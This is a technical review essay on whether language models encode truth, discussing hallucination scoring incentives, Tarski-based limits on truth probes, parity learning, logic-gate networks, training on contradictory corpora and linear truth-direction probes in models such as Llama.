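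"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above t, and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. At t = 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points. Here t is the Lockean threshold for belief, and the question states the stakes.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested a simple precaution on SimpleQA's 4,326 factual questions, using Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The model answers twice and abstains if it judges the answers inconsistent. Under ordinary marking, the precaution reduced errors but also lowered accuracy for all four models, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the question stated the marking scheme, the precaution improved the score at every penalty. Without it, all four models scored below zero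 when each mistake lost 3 or 9 points, so they would have scored higher by never answering.

The experiment measured incentives in testing and did not retrain any model. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) adds that the theory includes both missing knowledge and the reward for guessing as causes, but does not separate them empirically. The paper's own design compares questions about obscure but real things with questions that have no answer.

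Still, the result is a problem for the view that graded training keeps models from the truth. All-or-nothing marking encourages bluffing, while a score that takes confidence into account discourages it. Similarly, training on a bare verdict pushed a credence of 0.7 up to 1.

### A sentence about its own score

Jansma's *Truth is not a direction* uses a theorem of the logician Alfred Tarski to argue that no probe can be right about every sentence a network processes.

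Tarski proved that no consistent language that can describe its own sentences contains a word for "true" that works for all of them. With such a word, "'Snow is white' is true" would hold exactly when snow is white, and the same rule would apply to every other sentence. Now let L be the sentence "L is not true". By the rule, L is true exactly when L is not true, which is a contradiction.

Banning names like L, or the phrase "this sentence", would not prevent self-reference. Putting the words "yields a falsehood when it follows its own quotation" after their own quotation produces a sentence about the result of doing exactly that, which is the sentence itself. Logicians do the same in arithmetic by giving every sentence a number, so that a claim about numbers can also be a claim about sentences.

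Jansma replaces the word "true" with a probe's verdict and gives the network the sentence "The truth probe's score for this sentence evaluates to FALSE." Suppose the probe is always right. If it returns TRUE, the sentence must be true, which means the probe returns FALSE. If it returns FALSE, the sentence correctly reports the score, so it is true and a correct probe would have returned TRUE. Either way, the probe is wrong about this sentence. The argument works for any probe the language can describe, however engineers built it or trained the network.

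With an actual probe, though, there is no paradox, because we can run it and check the output. If the probe returns FALSE, the sentence is true and the probe has misclassified it, as anyone reading the output can tell. Another probe, attached to a different network, could classify the sentence correctly. People have the same limitation. If you ask Alice "Will you answer no to this question?", neither "yes" nor "no" is a correct reply, although everyone listening knows the right answer once she has spoken. This doesn't show that Alice can't represent truth.

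Jansma tried the attack on a small language model, Qwen3.5-4B. A probe trained on 120 labelled sentences classified 94% of 36 new ones correctly, and its only mistakes were on arithmetic, such as "five times seven is thirty-five". Its scores on the self-referring attack sentences were erratic. Self-reference alone didn't cause this, since the probe scored "This sentence is written in English" accurately. Jansma calls this a toy example, and it illustrates the argument without adding much evidence for it.

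Graded truth values help with some of these sentences. If a sentence has truth value x, its negation has 1 − x. "This sentence is not true" then requires x = 1 − x, which fails at 0 and 1 but holds at 0.5. More generally, any continuous function f from [0, 1] to [0, 1] has a point where f(x) = x. The difference f(x) − x is at least 0 at x = 0 and at most 0 at x = 1, so by continuity it equals 0 somewhere.

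No score from 0 to 1 is consistent for the sentence "This sentence has truth score less than 0.5". If its score is below 0.5, the sentence is true and should score 1. If its score is 0.5 or more, the sentence is false and should score 0. The required score jumps from 1 to 0 at 0.5, so it never equals the actual score. Jansma adds that having outputs between 0 and 1 isn't enough for an ordinary probe to solve even the simple liar paradox.

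The theorem matters very little for ordinary sentences. It gives no error rate for claims about capital cities, and a probe could be right about all of them. In principle it also applies beyond wordplay, because a probe is a program and a claim about its output can be rewritten as a claim about numbers. Any probe that accepts inputs of unlimited length is therefore wrong about some statement of pure arithmetic, though probably an enormously long one. Jansma points out that such limits have not seriously held back mathematics, and still expects probes to be useful for understanding models.

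### Even numbers without end

In *On the Learnability of Physical Concepts*, Achille and Soatto (2022) say that a network encodes a concept only if it classifies every possible example correctly, including the infinitely many outside its training set. They prove that no feed-forward network, in which signals pass once from input to output, can encode "even number" if it receives the number as a single quantity.

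The reason is easiest to see with rectifiers, which add corners to the network's output. A finite network has finitely many corners, and beyond the last one its output is a straight line, which can cross the 0.5 threshold at most once. From some number onwards, the network therefore classifies every number the same way, although even and odd numbers alternate forever. For networks that also use exponentials, as the logistic function does, Achille and Soatto rely on a theorem in logic. It implies that any set of numbers definable with addition, multiplication, order and the exponential function is a finite collection of intervals and points.

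This proof doesn't depend on differentiability either. Units that jump from 0 to 1, which backpropagation can't train directly, fail in the same way, because a finite network of them is constant beyond its last jump. By contrast, the function (1 + cos πx)/2 is smooth everywhere and returns exactly 1 for each even number and 0 for each odd one. The proposition doesn't apply to it, because the operations it allows cannot define a cosine over the whole number line.

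The restriction also disappears if the network can reuse its own output. Achille and Soatto describe a recurrent network that subtracts 1 from a counter at each step and flips a flag between 0 and 1. Starting from 3 with the flag at 0, it stops after four steps with the flag at 0, and from 2 it stops after three steps with the flag at 1. For any number, the final flag is 0 if the number is odd and 1 if it is even. A network that receives the digits one by one can check the last digit. A feed-forward network can come as close as one likes to the right answer on any bounded range, so its failure is limited to numbers beyond that range. Language models feed each token they produce back in as input, and Achille and Soatto accept that transformers can in principle encode any computable concept.

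Achille and Soatto doubt that current training methods would find such solutions. This part of their argument does concern stochastic gradient descent, the usual form of gradient descent, which estimates each step from a random batch of examples. They describe training as a trade-off between lowering the loss and limiting the information stored in the weights. A network may have to store a lot of information about a rule like parity before its loss falls at all, whereas each example it memorises lowers the loss immediately. A method that moves in small steps may therefore memorise the examples and never find the rule. Concepts that can be learned in stages, each of which lowers the loss a little, should be easier. This account is qualitative, and they illustrate it with a sketch of expected training curves that they label a cartoon. If they are right, the obstacle is the small steps, and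 an evolutionary search that changed a few weights at a time and kept only improvements would probably face it too.

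## Controlled experiments on small networks

Achille and Soatto expected gradient descent to memorise examples of parity and miss the rule. Thornton (1996) had already tested something close to this in *Backpropagation Can't Do Parity Generalisation*, training small networks on 15 of the 16 cases of a parity problem and checking their answer to the last one.

### Parity with one case left out

In 4-bit parity, the input is four binary digits and the output is 1 if an odd number of them are ones. Thornton trained each network on all but one randomly chosen case. He varied the number of hidden units, which lie between the input and the output, from 3 to 80. For each size he collected 20 runs in which the network had fitted its training cases almost perfectly. On the left-out case, networks of every size did considerably worse than chance.

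A network that had learned nothing useful should be right about half the time, so this result needs an explanation. Thornton argues that removing a case creates a misleading pattern in the others. Suppose the missing case is 1111, whose correct output is 0. The four inputs that differ from it in one digit (0111, 1011, 1101 and 1110) all have the output 1. Among the seven remaining cases that start with 1, four have the output 1. Among the three that start with 11, two do. The only remaining case that starts with 111 has the output 1. Matching any of the missing case's digits therefore favors the wrong answer, and the network gives that answer.

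C4.5, a program that builds decision trees without using gradients, got the missing case wrong in all 16 versions of the problem, so the failure isn't specific to backpropagation. The 15 training cases fit both parity and a function that matches parity everywhere except on the missing case. The data don't distinguish between them, so a learner can only get the missing case right if it already leans towards rules like parity.

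Thornton thought the difficulty would affect any "statistically neutral" problem, in which no single input value makes any output more likely than chance. One of his examples has 16 phrases such as "person consumes heat" (yes), "person consumes electricity" (no) and "computer dislikes heat" (yes), with one phrase left out. Replacing the words with numbers turns the problem into addition with a remainder, though it looks like a question about meaning. The networks' error here was around chance, perhaps because the misleading pattern is weaker. If "person consumes heat" is missing, four of the five phrases that differ from it in one word are "no", but "person consumes moisture" is "yes".

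Thornton concluded that backpropagation shares at least one limitation of the perceptron, the simple one-layer learner that Minsky and Papert criticised in the 1960s. The comparison is slightly unfair, because a perceptron can't compute parity with any weights, whereas Thornton's networks fitted every case they trained on and went wrong only where the data did not determine the answer.

Later researchers trained networks on much larger parity problems. *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (2024) describes one-layer transformers that learn the parity of 8, 16 or 32 particular digits out of 64. There are about 4.4 billion ways to choose 8 digits from 64, and no smaller group of digits gives any information about the answer. The networks learned to produce intermediate results before the final one. Training was efficient when the program supplied the correct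 intermediate results at each step, or when the network checked its own steps for consistency. With the consistency checks, the network learned the levels of the problem one after another.

There are about 18 quintillion possible 64-digit inputs, so a network cannot succeed by memorising them. Success is therefore good evidence that gradient descent can find a parity rule, though the intermediate steps provide help that Thornton's networks did not have. It also fits Achille and Soatto's suggestion that concepts are easier to learn in stages.

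*Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (2026) goes further, reporting that transformers can recover rules that are absent from their training data. In a test with seven symbolic operators, the model computed correct results beyond its training examples and wrote out the operator it had discovered as a step in a derivation. The paper presents this as something transformers can do in principle, and suggests that real subjects might even be easier than the test because many observations constrain each underlying rule. That is a reasonable hope, but a test with seven operators can't establish it. Thornton's missing case was hard because no other observation constrained it.

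### Networks that end up as logic gates

Parity also shows that a network can fit its data closely without computing an exact logical function. In *Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (2022), Petersen, Borgelt and colleagues used gradient descent to build networks made entirely of logic gates. Each gate takes two binary inputs and returns 0 or 1. There are 16 possible gates, including AND, OR and XOR, which returns 1 if exactly one input is 1. The connections between gates are random and fixed, so training only has to choose the gate at each position.

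Gradient descent cannot train logic gates directly, because a gate has no usable slope and there is no gate halfway between AND and OR. Petersen and colleagues therefore soften the network in two ways. First, they let values lie anywhere between 0 and 1 and replace each gate with a formula for the probability that it outputs 1, assuming its inputs are independent. For inputs a and b, AND becomes ab, OR becomes a + b − ab, and XOR becomes a + b − 2ab. Second, each position holds a mixture of all 16 two-input gates. Softmax turns 16 adjustable scores into weights, and the position outputs the weighted average of the gates' outputs.

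Suppose the shares are 0.5 for AND, 0.3 for XOR and 0.2 for OR, ignoring the other 13 gates. If both inputs are 1, AND and OR return 1 and XOR returns 0, so the average output is 0.7. If the target is 1, gradient descent should raise this output. The slope of the output with respect to a gate's score is the gate's share times its output minus the average. That is 0.5 × (1 − 0.7) = 0.15 for AND, 0.06 for OR and −0.21 for XOR, so the update raises the scores of AND and OR and lowers that of XOR.

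When the inputs are 1 and 0 and the target is 0, AND returns 0 and the others return 1, so the output is 0.5, which is too high. The slopes are −0.25 for AND, 0.15 for XOR and 0.10 for OR. The update raises AND again and lowers the other two. As training continues on such examples, AND's share approaches 1. When training ends, the program keeps the gate with the largest share at each position and discards the rest.

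On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, this last step changed the accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points, because most positions had already settled on one gate. If every position settled completely, binary inputs would produce binary values throughout the network, and there would be nothing to round. The table reports the accuracy of gate networks in their final form, with exact gates.

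| Task | Gate network | Its size | Ordinary network | Its size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small networks | 97.69% | 23 KB | 97.92% | 462 KB |
| MNIST, larger networks | 98.47% | 188 KB | 98.40% | 86 MB |
| CIFAR-10, 4 levels per colour | 57.39% | 250 KB | 50.79% | 48 MB |
| CIFAR-10, finer colours | 62.14% | 2.4 MB | 74.3% | 120 MB |

The best gate network scored 62.14% on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. The ordinary network scored 50.79%, but the two scores aren't directly comparable because the gate network had 32 levels for each colour and the ordinary network had 4. With 4 levels each, the gate network is ahead by about 6.6 points. An ordinary fully connected network with all 256 levels reached 74.3%, helped by training tricks that the gate networks didn't use. The gate networks are extremely small and fast for their accuracy, but they weren't the most accurate at classifying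 photographs.

Gate networks did well on some problems that have an exact rule. On the MONK problems, three small benchmarks with yes-or-no answers, they scored 100%, 90.9% and 97.7%, compared with 100%, 100% and 93.5% for an ordinary network. The third problem contains wrong labels, so the gate network seems to have been less affected by the noise. In a four-layer gate network that Petersen and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, XOR and its negation were the most common gates in the last layer. XOR is parity for two digits, so gradient descent learned the kind of function that Thornton found it failing to learn.

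These results count heavily against line 3 of the differentiability argument, the claim that training must replace truth with a graded quantity. Graded values were necessary only during training. The finished network contains only exact true-or-false operations, which gradient descent selected.

A network of exact logic gates can still give wrong answers. The larger MNIST network misclassifies about 1.5% of the digits. Petersen and colleagues also found it unhelpful for the output to be completely crisp. With a single binary output for each class, several classes might return 1 at once, with no way to choose between them. They instead use many outputs per class, for example 100 for each digit, and choose the class with the most ones. The classification therefore depends on a graded quantity, the count of ones, even though each gate is exact.

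### Rounding that cannot change the answer

In the networks of Petersen and colleagues, rounding is safe only because training usually pushes the gates close to a clear choice. Wright's ∂B nets train a soft version and then harden it, and the design of their functions gives a stronger guarantee that hardening is safe.

Wright calls a value between 0 and 1 a soft-bit and counts it as true if it is above ½. He requires every soft function to be "hard-equivalent" to a logical one, meaning that rounding the inputs and applying the logical function gives the same result as applying the soft function and rounding its output. The product ab fails this test for AND. Inputs of 0.6 and 0.6 both round to true, so AND should return true, but their product is 0.36, which rounds to false.

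Taking the smaller of the two inputs passes the test, because the minimum is above ½ exactly when both inputs are. However, it provides little gradient for training. The minimum of 0.6 and 0.7 is 0.6, and so is the minimum of 0.6 and 0.9. The slope with respect to the larger input is therefore zero, and the layers that produced that input receive no correction.

Wright's solution, which he calls margin packing, starts from the minimum and uses the average of the inputs to move the result between the minimum and ½. For two inputs above ½, the formula is ½ + ½(x + y)(min(x, y) − ½). With 0.6 and 0.7 it gives 0.565, and with 0.6 and 0.9 it gives 0.575. The result now depends on both inputs, but it can't cross ½ unless the minimum does. He builds soft versions of OR and implication in the same way. For a majority vote, he sorts the inputs and starts from the middle one. With inputs of 0.4, 0.9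 and 0.2, the middle value is 0.4, which is correctly below ½ because two of the three inputs are false.

The weights are soft-bits too. To learn whether to negate an input x, a unit computes 1 − w + x(2w − 1). If x is 0.9, a weight of 0.8 gives 0.74, which is still true, so the unit leaves x alone. A weight of 0.2 gives 0.26, which is false, so the unit negates x. Training can move the weight gradually between these values, and hardening then turns it into a single bit.

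If every function in a chain is hard-equivalent to its logical counterpart, so is the whole chain. Hardening the weights therefore leaves every yes-or-no output unchanged, except when some value is exactly ½. Wright's claim that the conversion loses no accuracy follows from this property and would also hold for a badly trained network. Only experiments can show how well the soft network performs. Wright calls his experiments preliminary and reports performance comparable with existing methods on standard machine-learning problems.

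The hard threshold still causes trouble in the loss. If an output of 0.51 already rounds to the correct answer, raising it doesn't change that answer, but it would still lower a smooth loss, and the resulting update might make the network get another example wrong. Wright therefore computes the loss from hardened outputs and uses a straight-through estimator only in the final layer, so that errors in its artificial slope don't build up through the rest of the network.

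The conversion establishes what a trained network can compute, but it is very little help in predicting which facts the network will get right. Experiments with text are needed to test whether training favours true statements.

### Training on contradictory answers

Text contains contradictions, and a language model has to predict all of it. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained transformers from scratch on mathematical problems with both right and wrong solutions, to see which solutions the models would prefer. The main corpus has 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation, each appearing once with a correct derivation and once with an error. The training data doesn't label which derivations are correct.

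Krestnikov compares two kinds of error. In one corpus the errors are random, so a derivation that should simplify 3(2x + 5) − 4x to 2x + 15 might arrive at 2x + 11. In another, one false rule applies to every problem of a given type. If the rule is a(b + c) = ab + c, the same problem always leads to 2x + 5, and anyone who has learned the rule can predict the wrong answers as easily as the right ones.

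Researchers usually measure a model's preference with pair accuracy, which is how often the model gives a correct solution a higher probability than an incorrect one. (Krestnikov averages over the length of the solution.) This measure has a serious flaw when errors can take many forms. Suppose there are 12 possible wrong answers and the model has learned only that half the answers are right. It gives the correct answer a probability of 0.5 and each wrong answer about 0.04. Its pair accuracy is 100%, although it puts as much total probability on the wrong answers as on the correct one.

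Krestnikov therefore calculates the correct answer's share of the total probability given to it and to every wrong answer the error generator could have produced. A model that reproduces the frequencies in its training text scores 50%. The table shows both measures for the random errors, but only the share for the single false rule, on problems where the right and wrong answers have the same length.

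| Parameters | Share for the correct answer, random errors | Pair accuracy, random errors | Share for the correct answer, one false rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 71.7% | 46.7% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 84.1% | 48.3% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 89.2% | 48.1% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 87.4% | 49.3% |

With random errors, the largest of these models assigns 59% of the probability to the correct answer, 9 points above the neutral 50%. Pair accuracy is more than 37 points above neutral, so it overstates the effect about fourfold. On a second corpus, in which each problem appears once with either a right or a wrong solution, a model of the same size assigned 59.4% to the correct answer, and the preference was already visible at 12 million parameters.

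The very low shares for the smaller models don't mean they prefer falsehoods. Krestnikov trained models of the same sizes on text with no false rule in it, and measured their shares on a set of 18 possible answers. The largest gave the correct answer 99.7%, but the smallest gave it only 64.1%, because it spread a lot of probability over answers it had never seen. Small models lose part of the share through poor arithmetic, which could hide a slight preference for the truth.

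The preference for correct solutions vanished at every model size when the false solutions all followed a single rule. The models' preference then depended on frequency. When 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, the smallest model preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs, and when 80% did, in 90%. Pair accuracy is a fair measure here because a single rule produces only one wrong answer per problem. Krestnikov found the same effect with 20,000 paragraphs from Wikipedia. He replaced names consistently, so that "France" always became "Japan" and "Paris" always became "Tokyo", and mixed the altered paragraphs with the originals. The models preferred the original paragraph in only 46% to 49% of pairs.

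The 86-million-parameter model did favor the right answer over one false rule, giving the right answer 55.6% of the time. That rule changed only the first multiplication in a problem and left the rest of the derivation correct. Krestnikov has no measured explanation for this result, so it remains unclear exactly which false rules a model can absorb.

The study started from the idea that training might favour truth because truth compresses well. A model has to memorise random errors one by one, whereas a correct theory, or a coherent false one, fits into a short description. Krestnikov tested this with false rules that store 1, 4, 16 or 64 constants. If the idea were right, the correct answer's share of the probability should have risen with the number of constants, but in the 86-million-parameter model it was 55.6%, 51.9%, 52.6% and 51.3%. In another test he drew each wrong answer from one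 of several false rules. Going from one rule to two raised pair accuracy from 47% to 79%, but the share moved from 47.9% to 47.8%. The model was dividing the same probability between two wrong answers.

Krestnikov presented the jump in pair accuracy as central evidence in the first version of the study. He now withdraws it, along with the claims that coherent errors do worse than chance and that the preference exists at every size. The study still includes some figures of the earlier kind, all from the smallest model. Pair accuracy with random errors is 79.5% when half the solutions are right, 59.9% when only a tenth are, and 57.7% in an invented world with 50 entities and 15 rules. These figures are not good evidence of a preference for truth, because the errors can take many forms.

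In a further experiment on models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, Krestnikov kept the set of possible wrong answers fixed and varied how the corpus chose among them. When the choice was random, the correct answer's share was between 54.5% and 56.8%. When the last digit of one number in the problem determined the choice, so the model could learn to predict the error, the share fell to between 43.1% and 44.7%. This suggests that predictable errors are harder to filter out. But the correct answer was still well ahead of the wrong answer used in the corpus. In a 474-million-parameter model, its share was 65.1% when compared with that answer alone. The fall might therefore reflect lower confidence in the arithmetic instead, and the saved results can't distinguish the two explanations.

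Lowering the loss does not explain the 59% either. Half the solutions are right, so cross-entropy on the training text is lowest when the correct answer gets exactly half the probability. The model's small preference for correct solutions is therefore modest evidence against line 4 of the argument, the claim that a system represents only what its training optimised, although giving correct answers more probability is far from representing truth.

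A small preference for correct answers, or even none, can produce a larger difference in what a model writes. If a model gives 45% to the correct answer and divides the other 55% evenly among a dozen errors, a program that prints the most likely answer will print the correct one. This advantage disappears if the 55% goes to a single wrong answer. The 86-million-parameter models wrote correct answers to 52.8% of new problems after training with random errors and to 35.5% after training with the false rule. None of the models solved any of the multi-step arithmetic problems.

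Krestnikov concludes that the training objective has no built-in "truth compass" in these settings. The models failed to filter out falsehoods that were consistent or learnable. The experiments used generated mathematics and models far smaller than commercial ones, so the results do not give error rates for commercial models. They agree with the earlier proofs that training on text cannot guarantee truth.

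### How next-word prediction can separate true from false

Krestnikov measured only the models' outputs. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) looked inside a much simpler model to see whether learning to predict text can give a network an internal signal for truth.

The experiments rest on the idea that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. In a collection of news articles in which annotators had marked events as certainly true or certainly false, about 2.1% of the events were false. If false events were scattered at random, two events from the same article would both be false in 0.044% of cases. The actual figure was 0.09%, about twice as high. One false claim in an article is therefore some reason to doubt the next, and a language model that uses this pattern can predict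 the text better.

Their artificial text exaggerates this tendency. Each example has four tokens that form two subject-attribute pairs, such as "France, Paris, Japan, Tokyo". With probability ρ both attributes are correct. Otherwise both are random, as in "France, Rome, Japan, Lima". When the model reaches "Japan", it should predict "Tokyo" confidently if the first pair was correct and spread its probability widely otherwise. If there are many possible attributes, knowing whether the example is truthful lowers the loss on the last token by the entropy of ρ, which measures that uncertainty in bits. This is one bit when ρ is 0.5 and about 0.08 bits when ρ is 0.99.

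The model has one attention layer, which lets it combine information from earlier tokens, and a normalisation step that rescales the resulting vector to a fixed length. After training, "France" contributes a vector for "Paris" minus a vector for "France", and "Paris" contributes the negative of this difference, so the two contributions cancel when the words occur together. If "France" occurs with "Rome", the sum is "Paris" minus "France" plus "Italy" minus "Rome", which does not cancel.

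The leftover affects the next prediction through the normalisation. If the four leftover vectors are perpendicular to each other and have length 1, and the rest of the model's vector also has length 1, then the total length is 1 after a true pair and √5, or about 2.24, after a false one. After a false pair, the rescaling therefore shrinks every score to less than half its size. Smaller scores give flatter probabilities, which improve the model's predictions after a falsehood. The leftover "Paris" also competes with "Tokyo" as the next answer. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that, in this arrangement, the correct attribute scores higher than all others after a true pair but only ties for the highest score after a false one.

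They also prove that a linear probe, which adds up the model's internal values with fixed weights and compares the total with a threshold, cannot separate the true pairs from the false ones without the normalisation. Without that step, the vector is the sum of one part that depends on the country and another that depends on the city, so the probe's total is a country score plus a city score. The total would have to be above the threshold for France with Paris and Italy with Rome, and below it for France with Rome and Italy with Paris. But the two true pairs contain the same four scores as the two false pairs, so their totals have the same sum, which can't be both above and below twice the threshold. A perceptron cannot compute the parity of two binary digits for the same reason. The normalisation overcomes this difficulty because the length of a vector is not a sum of separate country and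 city scores.

In a further set of experiments, training adjusted every part of the model, including the token vectors and the attention. The data had 512 subjects and 512 attributes, and 99% of the examples were truthful. Within about 1,000 batches, the model had memorised the correct attributes and gave them a probability near 1 in both true and false examples. After around 7,500 batches, a linear probe abruptly became able to tell true examples from false ones, so the model had learned the facts well before it represented whether the text agreed with them.

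This is a direct counterexample to line 4 of the argument. The loss scored only the next token and had no term for truth, yet training produced an internal state that records whether a statement is correct, and the model uses that state to adjust its confidence. Ravfogel and colleagues found that the arrangement can appear even when every training example is true, so the model separates false statements from true ones without having seen a false one in training. That result is fragile. When they also trained the attention on only true text, the model learned to attend only to the current token and lost the information needed to detect a false pair.

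In this model, "true" means only the attribute that usually accompanies a subject in the training data, so the internal state compares a statement with what the model has memorised. If most examples paired Australia with Sydney, the model would memorise Sydney and treat "Australia, Canberra" as false. The false attributes are also random, like the errors that Krestnikov's larger models could partly filter out. If half the examples instead used the correct attributes and the other half used one fixed set of wrong ones, a model could still lower its loss by inferring which set an example came from, and a probe might separate the two sets perfectly. But both sets would be equally common and consistent, so nothing in the text would show which one was true.

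## Measurements of truth inside trained language models

Ravfogel and colleagues used a probe to find a truth signal inside a toy model, and other researchers have looked for one in language models trained on ordinary text. A probe receives only some of a model's internal values, not the text.

### Building and testing a probe

After each layer, a language model holds a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers and 4,096 activations per token at each layer. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, ran 1,594 statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" through this model, half of them true and half false. They saved the activations at the final full stop, because only that token can receive information from the whole statement.

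They fitted a probe to 1,116 of the statements and kept 478 for testing. If h is the list of activations for a statement and μ is the average list over the training statements, the probe's output is

p = σ(w · (h − μ)),

where the dot means multiplying each number by its own weight and adding up the results. Gradient descent on cross-entropy adjusts the weights w while the language model stays fixed. Researchers call w a truth direction, since moving the activations along it raises p and moving them at right angles to it changes nothing.

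Suppose the activations had only two numbers, with (3, 4) and (1, 6) for two true statements and (−1, 4) and (−3, 6) for two false ones. The average is (0, 5), and the weights (1, 0) separate the two groups. A new statement with activations (2.5, 1) scores 2.5, so p is 0.92. *The Geometry of Truth*, by Marks and Tegmark, describes a method that finds a direction without gradient descent, by subtracting the average for false statements from the average for true ones. Here that gives (2, 5) − (−2, 5) = (4, 0), which points the same way as (1, 0).

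A probe with 4,096 weights can fit almost any labelling of 1,116 statements, including a random one, so only its results on new statements are evidence that it works. Researchers often report the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. A value of 0.5 means the scores rank statements no better than chance, and 0 means every false statement scores higher than every true one. Testing on a new topic is harder and more informative than testing on new statements about the same topic.

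A probe that performs well may have learned the task by itself. Communications of the ACM's *Language Models Wrestle with Gaps in Understanding* describes a control by Charles Jin, who trained a language model on programs for a simulated robot and probed it for the robot's position and direction. He then changed the meanings of the commands. If the probe had been working out the robot's movements by itself, it should have adapted to the new meanings. It did not, so the language model had probably been tracking the robot's position and direction.

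### Early probes and the word "not"

In 2022, Burns and colleagues searched for a truth direction without labels. Their method looks for a direction along which a statement and its negation get opposite scores. This condition doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true", because scores of 0.9 and 0.1 satisfy it as well as 0.1 and 0.9 do. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, point out that properties other than truth, such as "believed by most Westerners", also satisfy it.

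In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained probes on labeled sentences and reported high accuracy, but their data contained no negated sentences. When Levinstein and Herrmann added negated sentences to a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even though they had trained the probes on other negated sentences. Marks and Tegmark then found evidence that simple probes could transfer between topics, but the direction that best separated true from false sentences like "Paris is in France" differed from the best direction for sentences with "not".

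Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler proposed in 2024 that two directions in a model's activations separate true sentences from false ones. A general direction does so whatever the wording. The other depends on polarity (whether the sentence contains "not"), and sorts affirmative sentences correctly but negated ones the wrong way round. It therefore gives "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" similar scores, which suggests that it records whether the city and the country belong together.

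A statement of this type is true if the city and country match and it lacks the word "not", or if they don't match and it contains "not". Its truth is the parity of two yes-or-no facts, which a linear probe cannot compute from a separate signal for each. If a linear probe can read the truth of sentences both with and without "not", the network must already have combined the two signals.

Poulis and colleagues traced the two directions that Bürger and colleagues found through the layers of Llama-3.1-8B. They trained probes on affirmative sentences only. From layer 4 these probes separated true from false almost perfectly on new affirmative sentences, but between layers 4 and 10 their AUROC on negated sentences was close to 0, meaning they almost always scored false sentences above true ones. At layer 7 the polarity-dependent direction explained about 38% of the variation related to truth,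 and the general direction about 10%. At layer 12 each explained about 33%, and in the middle layers the general direction came to explain the larger share. The two directions therefore seem to be a stage in the computation, and some probes in earlier studies may have failed because they were applied to layers that were too early.

The same probes did badly when checking a statement took several steps. One task used statements like "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." A probe trained on such statements had an AUROC of 0.82, but one trained on lists of two cities had only 0.57. For arithmetic, probes worked well on sums with one operation and poorly on those with two or three. Poulis and colleagues did not check whether the model itself answered these questions correctly, and they acknowledge that the information might be present in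 a form that a linear probe at the last token would miss.

The wording around a statement also mattered. Putting "Is the following correct?" before simple facts made the best truth direction almost perpendicular to the old one. The angle alone shows little, because two perpendicular directions can hold the same information. For example, if both numbers in a two-number list were positive for true statements and negative for false ones, a probe on either number alone would be perfect, and the two probes would be perpendicular. A better test is whether the old probes still work with the question added, and at some layers they did not.

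### True, false and neither

Most of these studies classify every statement as true or false. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) argue that a probe needs a third label for claims about which the model has learned nothing. They count a statement as true if the model's knowledge K gives it enough support, P(φ | K) ≥ ζ, where ζ is a threshold. They count it as false if its negation has enough support, and as neither if both fall short. With a threshold of 0.9 for both, a statement with probability 0.6 whose negation has probability 0.4 would count as neither.

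The third answer describes what the model has learned, so every statement could still be either true or false in fact. For a model with coherent credences, this answer would cover the middle part of the probability scale. But Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad don't assume that a model's support for a statement and its support for the negation add up to 1. A model may have no support for either one if neither name in the statement appeared in its training data.

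Earlier probes have been criticised for making three assumptions. The first is that truth and falsehood lie at opposite ends of a single axis. The second is that the researchers' labels match what the model has learned. "The city of Bissau is in Congo" is false, but a model whose training data never mentioned Bissau has no basis for classifying it as false. The third is that the last token holds the whole signal, although in "The city of Riga is in Latvia." the truth is already settled at "Latvia", before the full stop.

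The sAwMIL method treats a sentence as a bag of tokens with a single label. One probe separates true statements from everything else.

- The program first fits a support vector machine, a classifier that looks for the widest gap between two groups. Every token from a false or "neither" sentence should score −1 or less. For a true sentence, only the average score has to reach a set value, calculated as if one token were +1 and the rest −1. For ten tokens that is (1 − 9)/10, or −0.8.
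- It then relabels the tokens of the true sentences. A token becomes positive if it is among the highest-scoring and belongs to the part that settles the claim, such as "Latvia". All the others become negative.
- Finally, it fits an ordinary support vector machine to the relabelled tokens.

Two more probes do the same for "false" and "neither", and softmax turns the three scores into probabilities. Conformal prediction then compares each result with a set of held-back examples and returns every label that would not be unusual. These include the correct label at least 90% of the time on average, provided that new statements come from the same source as the held-back ones. If no label or more than one is returned, the probe abstains.

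Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad wrote about 22,700 statements on the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the meanings of words, some of them containing "not". For the "neither" statements, they generated names that look real, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", and checked that no such places existed. They tested 16 open models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. Seven were base models and nine were chat models, two of them tuned on biomedical data. All 16 date from 2024 and have about 3 to 14 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

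The two-way probes separated true statements from false ones fairly well when they used only the last token. They could abstain, which counted as "neither", but they often confidently labeled statements about invented places true or false. With the mean-difference probe on one Llama model, most of the "neither" statements about cities fell in the regions for confident "true" and "false" answers. The probe also scored words that come before any claim has been made, such as "the city of". Asking the models directly was also unreliable, because many of them overused one answer.

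The table gives sAwMIL's Matthews correlation, averaged over the 16 models. The correlation is 1 for perfect sorting into the three classes and 0 for random sorting.

| Probe trained on | Tested on cities | Tested on medicines | Tested on words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.96 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Medicines | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Words | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.87 |

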